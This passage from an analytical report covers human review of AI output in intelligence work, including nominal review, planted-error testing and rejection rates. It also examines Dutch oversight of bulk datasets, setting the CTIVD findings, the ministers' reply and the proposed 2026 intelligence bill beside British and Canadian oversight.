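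Agencies therefore seem fairly likely to keep a person responsible for the judgement, but much less likely to keep the same amount of checking. An agency can cut a review from two hours to ten minutes without changing its policy, and nobody outside would notice. Competition is also a better reason for some cuts than for others. A rival's speed makes a late warning of an attack more dangerous, but it does little to make a paper on Tarsia's navy in 2035 more urgent, and it doesn't excuse errors in that paper.

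### When human review is only nominal

A reviewer's signature shows that she approved a paper, but her ability to find mistakes in it depends first on how much time she has. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. If an officer supervises ten agents and each finishes a task every 15 minutes, she has 90 seconds to review each result. That is enough time to check a ship count against a photograph, but not the reasoning behind an assessment.

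Agencies can give reviewers time more easily than expertise. The June memorandum calls for training in AI's abilities and limits, and Ratcliffe wants more officers to be as comfortable with code as with human sources. Neither skill would help a reviewer notice that a summary has left out the word "exercise", because that requires knowing Tarsia's navy or at least reading the original. Raman told the conference where Gabbard spoke that the CIA wants analysts who combine critical thinking with technical knowledge. Such people are scarce, and it may be easier to find two reviewers who have both skills between them.

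Reviewers also need access to the sources, which secrecy can restrict. Under Directive 505, if a model could reveal secrets it has been exposed to, its output normally gets the highest classification and tightest restrictions applied to any of that material. Suppose the Tarsia model has processed reports from the agent in the port authority. The shipping expert best able to correct its summary of ordinary shipping data may then not be allowed to read it. Staff can apply a lower classification where the guidance allows, but only if someone asks. The Butler Review found much the same fault in Britain's handling of Iraq, which did not involve AI.

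A reviewer must also be free to reject the AI's output. Directive 505 gives her the formal power to do so, but using it may mean missing a deadline, annoying a director who has praised the tool, or explaining why a colleague accepted the same output last week. She also needs another way to do the work. If the agency has moved its linguists to other jobs, an analyst who rejects a machine translation has no translation. Agencies that want reviewers to be able to reject output in practice will need to keep some staff practiced in the old methods, which reduces the savings that justified the software.

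An agency can use rejection rates to detect a nominal review, but only if it knows roughly how often its drafts are wrong. If 5 per cent of 500 drafts contain a serious error, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of those errors should send back about 20 drafts. A reviewer who sends back only two is missing nearly all the errors. Without the error rate, two rejections could equally mean that the drafts were excellent.

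An agency could measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches by planting some in drafts, without telling her which ones, and removing them before release. If she finds 14 of 20, her score is 70 per cent, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. If she finds 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, so the agency should copy them from errors its own tools have made. It should also run the test both in a quiet week and during a crisis, because a reviewer may find far fewer mistakes when a minister is waiting to make a decision.

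## What oversight bodies find and how it bears on public legitimacy

An agency can plant mistakes to test its own reviewers, but outsiders have to rely on its own account of the results. External oversight by courts, parliaments, commissioners or independent review bodies gives them another source. Analysts want to know whether an AI output is right, while overseers also ask whether the agency had a good enough reason to process the data. An agency could break the law by running a model on a list of airline passengers, even if the model found every spy and made no errors.

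The Netherlands provides unusually detailed public evidence. CTIVD, the committee that reviews the country's two intelligence services, examined how they use bulk datasets, which are large collections of personal data, mostly about people who are not under investigation. Its report, *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), has no secret version or annex and includes every breach the committee found. Ministers sent it to parliament on 1 July 2026. Eight weeks later the cabinet proposed a law that would give the services more room to use such data, including with AI.

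### Who authorises and who reviews

The General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) investigates threats such as terrorism and espionage, and the MIVD is its military counterpart. Under a 2017 act, they may use their powers only when this is necessary, proportionate to the aim, and less intrusive than any other method that would work. Several bodies check whether the services meet these conditions.

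| Body | When it acts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible minister | Beforehand | Permits most intrusive methods; decides which staff may see each bulk dataset |
| TIB, the approval board | After the minister, before the service acts | Blocks a permission that it finds unlawful |
| CTIVD, the review committee | During and afterwards | Inspects systems, publishes findings, handles complaints; can order the destruction of some datasets |
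| Courts | In particular cases | Decide appeals by ministers; permit the use of lawyers' confidential messages |
| Parliament | Afterwards | Holds ministers to account |

The TIB assessed 4,615 requests in 2025, up from 4,445 the year before. If it took them one at a time over 250 eight-hour days, it would have 26 minutes for each. Its staff can prepare the files, and some requests only renew earlier ones, but the board still depends heavily on how the services describe their plans. If a service writes "automated analysis" in a request without explaining what the software will look for, the board can't judge whether the analysis is proportionate.

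A temporary act, in force since July 2024, has already moved some checks from before the event to after it. Rathenau Instituut's *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026), a briefing for parliament from a Dutch research institute on technology and society, notes that the act removed the board's check on automated analysis of one type of bulk data. It adds that the 2017 act has no stronger safeguards for intimate data or for more powerful methods of analysis.

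The review committee was not immediately ready to take over. By October 2025 it could supervise everything in the temporary act except the automated analysis of bulk interception data, according to *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), a government letter on how the act was working. The gap did little harm because the services had barely been able to use that power. But a parliament that moves a check from one body to another needs to make sure the new body has the people and equipment to carry it out.

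### What the committee found about bulk datasets

The review committee accepts that bulk datasets are useful. The AIVD once used location data from a bulk dataset to identify Dutch people who had joined Islamic State, and the MIVD used another to protect soldiers in Afghanistan. The services also analyse shipping patterns in the North Sea to work out what foreign vessels are doing there, much as the Tarsia desk would.

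The committee recognised that AI could make these datasets both more valuable and more intrusive. Like the analysts, it sees AI as useful but risky, though its concern is the risk to the people in the data, while analysts worry mainly about the risk to their own judgements.

Before staff may use a bulk dataset, the service must assess how much the data reveals about people's identities, locations, contacts and private messages. The minister then sets one of three levels of access.

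| Access | Who may see the data | Latest review of whether to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Staff who need it for their work | 36 months |
| Restricted | Teams with permission for up to a year; designated groups of staff | 24 months |
| Strictly restricted | As above, but teams may only run approved searches | 12 months |

The review periods in the table apply to datasets that the services obtained under their general powers, for example by buying them or getting them from an informant or a foreign partner. Datasets they obtained by hacking or through agents have a limit of 18 months, which the minister can extend by a year at a time. The review committee can overrule an extension.

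The committee concluded that these safeguards were adequate on paper but that the services did not apply them properly. It found that staff had access to restricted data without permission in several cases. Some reviews were late or had never taken place. The MIVD had stored data that nobody was managing, and the committee could not establish which datasets it came from. The MIVD deleted this data during the investigation.

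It is hard to tell from the services' logs how serious the access problem was. The logs record who looked something up, but often not whether that person had permission at the time, because staff change departments and access rules change. The lack of recorded abuse is therefore weak evidence that none took place. To their credit, the services found and reported most of the known incidents themselves, but this also means the overseer learned mainly about what the services were able to notice.

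The rules also often give the more sensitive data weaker protection. Datasets obtained through general powers have looser time limits than those from hacking or agents, yet the services restrict access to them more often. The committee advised the government to base the rules on how far a dataset intrudes on people's rights instead of on how the service obtained it.

Some findings were favourable. Both services had separately assessed some of the same datasets and proposed the same access level each time. The committee found no prohibited data in its sample about matters such as religion, health or sexual life. However, it had chosen the datasets for their risk, so the breaches it found can't be used to estimate how common breaches are. The investigation also did not cover cable interception or the sharing of data with foreign services.

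### Data used to improve models

The finding closest to AI is that some departments used bulk datasets to improve models or applications, or to help colleagues carry out operations, without following the rules for bulk data. The services call this work "support". The departments set no access levels and applied no time limits. The committee ruled this unlawful, because the law makes no exception for support work. It accepted that the services had kept the data within a small group of staff, which gave people reasonable protection in practice.

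*The intelligence services want more power*, by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, goes further and says the services use people's data "to train AI that keeps an eye on us". The committee refers only to improving models or applications. That often involves training, so Bits of Freedom may be right, but it could also mean testing a translation program on real messages or correcting how a search tool handles foreign names. The group still has good reason to raise the issue. If a service trains a model on a dataset and then destroys the dataset on time, it could keep using the patterns the model learned indefinitely, and the time limit would then have little effect.

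In *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*, their reply to the report, the interior and defence ministers, Heerma and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), conceded that support work had no legal basis. They promised to address this in the new law and said the services would talk to the committee about how to handle this work until then.

The committee also reported no sign that the services had used improper algorithms. This is weak evidence about AI, because the datasets the committee examined contained identifying details, such as telephone numbers, that staff searched one at a time, and looking up the name attached to a number hardly involves an algorithm.

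Dutch law would allow a tougher examination of AI than this. It requires the services to process data carefully, and the committee takes this to include keeping the data correct and up to date, because reliable intelligence depends on it. A reviewer could therefore ask how often a model's flags are wrong, which would also interest analysts.

### Why the ministers refused to assess datasets together

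The ministers accepted most of the committee's recommendations wholly or in part and rejected one. In the rejected recommendation, the committee had asked for a way to decide when the services should assess several datasets together, because staff can combine results from them within one investigation.

Suppose an intelligence service holds two datasets covering the same million people. One is a medical file with dates of birth and postal districts but no names. The other is an address list with all three. If there are 25,000 possible dates of birth and 1,000 districts, and people are spread evenly across them, about 40 people share each date and 1,000 live in each district. But there are 25 million combinations of date and district, so about 96 per cent of people share theirs with no one else. Anyone who joins the two datasets can therefore put a name to nearly every medical record, which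 neither dataset allows on its own.

The committee had asked for a framework to decide which combinations of datasets needed a joint assessment. Heerma and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius objected that the services might have to judge every dataset in light of all the others, and that even datasets that intrude very little on privacy would then very probably come under stricter rules than they do now. That is a fair concern about a rule covering all possible combinations, but the committee had asked for a way to select among them. A service could decide whether a joint assessment is needed when somebody proposes to join two datasets, instead of when each one arrives.

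AI makes the refusal harder to defend. Joining lists by hand takes time, so staff do it when they have a reason. Software can compare every dataset it has access to, match names despite different spellings, and repeat the process every night. The intrusion then depends more on which datasets the software can reach than on what any one of them contains.

The ministers did tighten another rule, which lets the services treat a dataset as less sensitive if anyone can get hold of it. The services had sometimes applied it to stolen data for sale online, or to data whose origin they could not establish. They now treat data as not public if its status is unclear, but they still don't rule out treating leaked or purchased data as public. British law has a better test. Its lighter regime applies if the people in the dataset could have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. One factor is whether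 they published the data themselves or agreed to its publication, and patients whose records a hacker has put up for sale did neither.

### A bill that would let AI look first

On 28 August 2026 the cabinet opened a public consultation on the *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten*, a new law for both services. One clause would let them run AI on a bulk dataset before anyone has decided whether their staff may look at it, according to DutchNews' *Intelligence watchdogs warn new spy powers threaten rule of law* (2026). At present nobody may use a dataset for the services' tasks until the minister has set its level of access.

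The government's main argument is that the intelligence and security services need to act faster. Rijksoverheid's *Start consultatie nieuwe Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* (2026) cites the war in Europe, Russian attempts to obtain police data, Chinese hackers and terrorists who recruit young people online. The services need approval for each hack, and the government says that opponents often move too fast for this. Under the bill, the services could act sooner when it is obvious who the adversary is.

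The services could also designate whole organisations as adversaries. Hugo Hillenaar, who chairs the review committee, told the broadcaster NOS that if a university works with such an organisation, the services might be able to investigate a particular employee without anyone separately assessing whether they needed to, DutchNews reported. Hillenaar also objected to unlimited use of data from health screening or from the hack of Odido, a telecoms company, because most of the people in the data have nothing to do with spying or terrorism.

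The review committee and the approval board published a joint response on 9 September. In its announcement, CTIVD (2026) called the bill "not in balance", because it widens powers while leaving safeguards unchanged or reducing them. The supervisors questioned whether several parts were necessary and proportionate, including the use of AI. They welcomed the plan to put internal compliance and audit into law, provided the staff responsible are independent. They also wanted parliament to judge the changes together, since modest changes can add up to a large one. The ministers had refused to look at datasets in that way.

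Speed is a much better argument for some parts of the bill than for others. A hacker can change servers within hours, so a long wait for approval may make an operation pointless. But a bulk dataset usually remains available while a minister decides who may see it. If it contains a clue to an imminent attack, a fast-track decision on access would deal with the emergency without letting AI examine every other dataset before approval.

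The bill would also merge the two supervisors into one body, the CTT. The CTT could stop unlawful investigations, and a judge would settle disputes over its binding decisions. This would give it more power than the present review committee has. However, the supervisors say the CTT would get too little money and too few people, and that the bill would postpone some independent checks and weaken others, according to Dagblad010's *Forse kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026).

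Combining warrant approval and inspection in one office doesn't have to weaken oversight. In Britain, an independent judicial commissioner must approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has done so, and the commissioner's office also inspects the agencies afterwards. Its inspectors can therefore tell the commissioners when an agency's practice differs from what its warrant applications described. Canada separates the tasks. An Intelligence Commissioner approves certain authorisations in advance, and a review agency, NSIRA, examines activities later, so reviewers are less likely to defend a decision made by their own colleagues.

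Britain and Canada both apply general tests to AI. British commissioners consider whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and Canada's NSIRA considers whether a use of powers was lawful, reasonable and necessary. These tests are flexible enough for new technology, but they work only if the overseer knows it is being used. A judge who reads that an agency will "search" a dataset may imagine an officer typing in a telephone number, when the agency means that a model will score everyone in it.

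### Whether a machine's reading intrudes less than a person's

The clause on running AI first makes most sense if software intrudes less than a person does, and that assumption has some merit. Most people would rather have a program scan their medical file for the word "explosives" than have an officer read it. The officer might recognise a neighbour or gossip, but if a program discards a file, nobody learns anything from it.

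Dutch technicians already make a "quickscan" of a new dataset to see what it contains and how it is organised, and remove data the services don't need before analysts get access. AI might protect people's privacy at this stage by finding medical details in a free-text column and deleting them before anyone saw them. But a similar program could score everyone in the dataset for their resemblance to known spies. A law that allows AI to examine data before analysts do should specify which of these uses it permits, who may see the results and when the services must delete them. Deletion rules matter because the services keep quickscans even after destroying the dataset.

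The comparison with human reading also leaves out scale. The committee approved of the way staff search bulk datasets because they look up particular details and leave the rest unexamined, whereas a model that scores everybody examines the whole dataset. Staff who look up 400 people in a dataset of five million see 400 records. If a model scans all five million and wrongly flags one person in a thousand, about 5,000 people with no connection to any threat come to the services' attention. Officers will then look into some of them, so using the model leads to more human reading.

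AI models can also infer sensitive information that nobody recorded. Dutch law generally forbids the services from processing information about a person's religion, health or trade union membership. A location dataset may have no column for any of these, but a model can infer them from regular visits to a mosque, a cancer clinic or a union office. Removing prohibited data beforehand doesn't solve this, because the model produces the sensitive information itself.

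In a 2021 judgment on British bulk interception, the European Court of Human Rights held that the interference with privacy grows as the process moves from collection to examination by analysts, but that safeguards must apply at every stage. On this reasoning, the rules may be lighter while only machines process the data, but some rules must apply before an analyst sees it.

### Legality, accountability and public acceptance

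The review committee gives three reasons for having safeguards: they protect people from unlawful or disproportionate use of the services' powers, allow others to hold the services and ministers to account despite the secrecy, and are essential to public trust and legitimacy. A government can achieve one of these aims and fail at another.

The "support" work is unlawful now because no law provides for it. If parliament creates a legal basis, the same staff could lawfully use the same data on the same computers the next day, so legality alone may resolve few concerns about the work. The committee therefore recommended that any new legal basis come with protections for the people in the data.

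Accountability means that somebody must explain a decision and answer for it. The supervisors complained that the bill would let ministers delegate more decisions to officials within the services, which would move those decisions further from parliament. A minister can still resign over a scandal she knew nothing about, but she can't explain why the service needed a particular dataset if she never considered that question herself.

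Public acceptance can differ from both, as it did in the Netherlands. In an advisory referendum in March 2018, 49.4 per cent of voters opposed the 2017 act, 46.5 per cent supported it and the rest cast blank votes. The act was still valid, and it took effect that May after the government made some changes. The result doesn't show what people now think of AI in intelligence work, because voters answered one question about a whole law, only about half the electorate took part, and Russia had not yet launched its full invasion of Ukraine.

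Reactions to the new bill come mostly from people with a professional interest in it, so they don't show how many citizens share their views. Privacy First predicted mass surveillance and Bits of Freedom warned of breaches of fundamental rights, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nieuwe inlichtingenwet onder vuur om massa-surveillance* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Zorgen in Kamer over toezicht AIVD en MIVD-wet* (2026) reported that Barbara Kathmann, an opposition member of the lower house, said oversight would shrink, while the cabinet called it "robust". The debate record, Tweede Kamer's *Verslag CD van 3 september 2026* (2026), includes the argument that the services depend on people's trust that the state's secret power is also its most closely controlled power.

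Experts told the public broadcaster in EenVandaag's *Nieuwe spionagewet* (2026) that independent oversight was crucial. But some objections don't depend on how good the oversight is. In *De nieuwe AIVD/MIVD wet* (2026), Hubert, a former member of the approval board, accepts that a safe democracy needs some secret services and would miss threats with too few. But he argues that collecting too much data endangers a future democracy, even if the government promises the best possible oversight. A later government could inherit the data and the AI tools, then weaken the overseers. Collecting less data and destroying it sooner would partly answer this objection, but better inspections can't.

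The Dutch record also suggests that analysts' doubts about AI may not be the main reason governments seek public legitimacy. The ministers' reply to the committee discussed privacy, legal duties and the need for bulk data, but did not mention any worry that AI might mislead an analyst. The referendum and earlier public unrest over bulk data give them reason enough to talk about safeguards. Analysts' doubts are more likely to explain why agencies want human review of AI output.

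### Whether oversight changes what the services do

One case in the committee's report shows that oversight can change a decision. A service asked to keep a dataset past its time limit, and the committee warned that it was considering using its power to overrule the extension. The service withdrew the request and did not keep the data past the original limit. The official record therefore shows that the committee has never used this power, which on its own might mislead readers into thinking that the power was useless or that the services had never needed correcting.

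Recommendations have had less effect. The committee criticised the services' data management in a series of earlier reports on the 2017 act. Bits of Freedom won a complaint over data the services had kept too long, and the services had to delete it at once. Yet in 2026 the committee again found late reviews and data with no valid end date. The binding power may work better because it applies to a particular dataset on a particular date, whereas a recommendation to improve data management has no deadline and no penalty for delay. One withdrawn request is too little evidence to be sure.

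There are signs of improvement. The services moved some datasets to better systems during the investigation, and their periodic reviews had led them to destroy others. Ministers accepted the recommendation to improve the logs but warned that this would take a long time and depend on what was technically feasible. Until the logs improve, neither the services nor the committee can show that only authorised staff see restricted data, so the public would have to take any assurance of this on trust.

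Overseers also need to know whether intruding on people's privacy achieves anything. The approval board still had concerns that intercepting internet cables produced too little to justify the intrusion, according to a May 2026 letter from the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The review committee recommended "data lineage", which means automatically tracing each piece of data from its source to the reports that use it. The service would struggle, for example, to argue that a dataset on two million people was necessary if it had contributed to no report in three years. The ministers agreed to investigate the idea but cited the cost of storage and the complexity of their systems as concerns.

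Analysts would benefit from the same record. It could show them which facts in their papers came from a bulk dataset, and a version covering AI could also show which model had selected or translated those facts. But lineage records cover only the data that reaches a report. An overseer would also need the discarded files and failed leads to judge what AI had missed or whom it had wrongly flagged, and a privacy law may require the service to destroy both.
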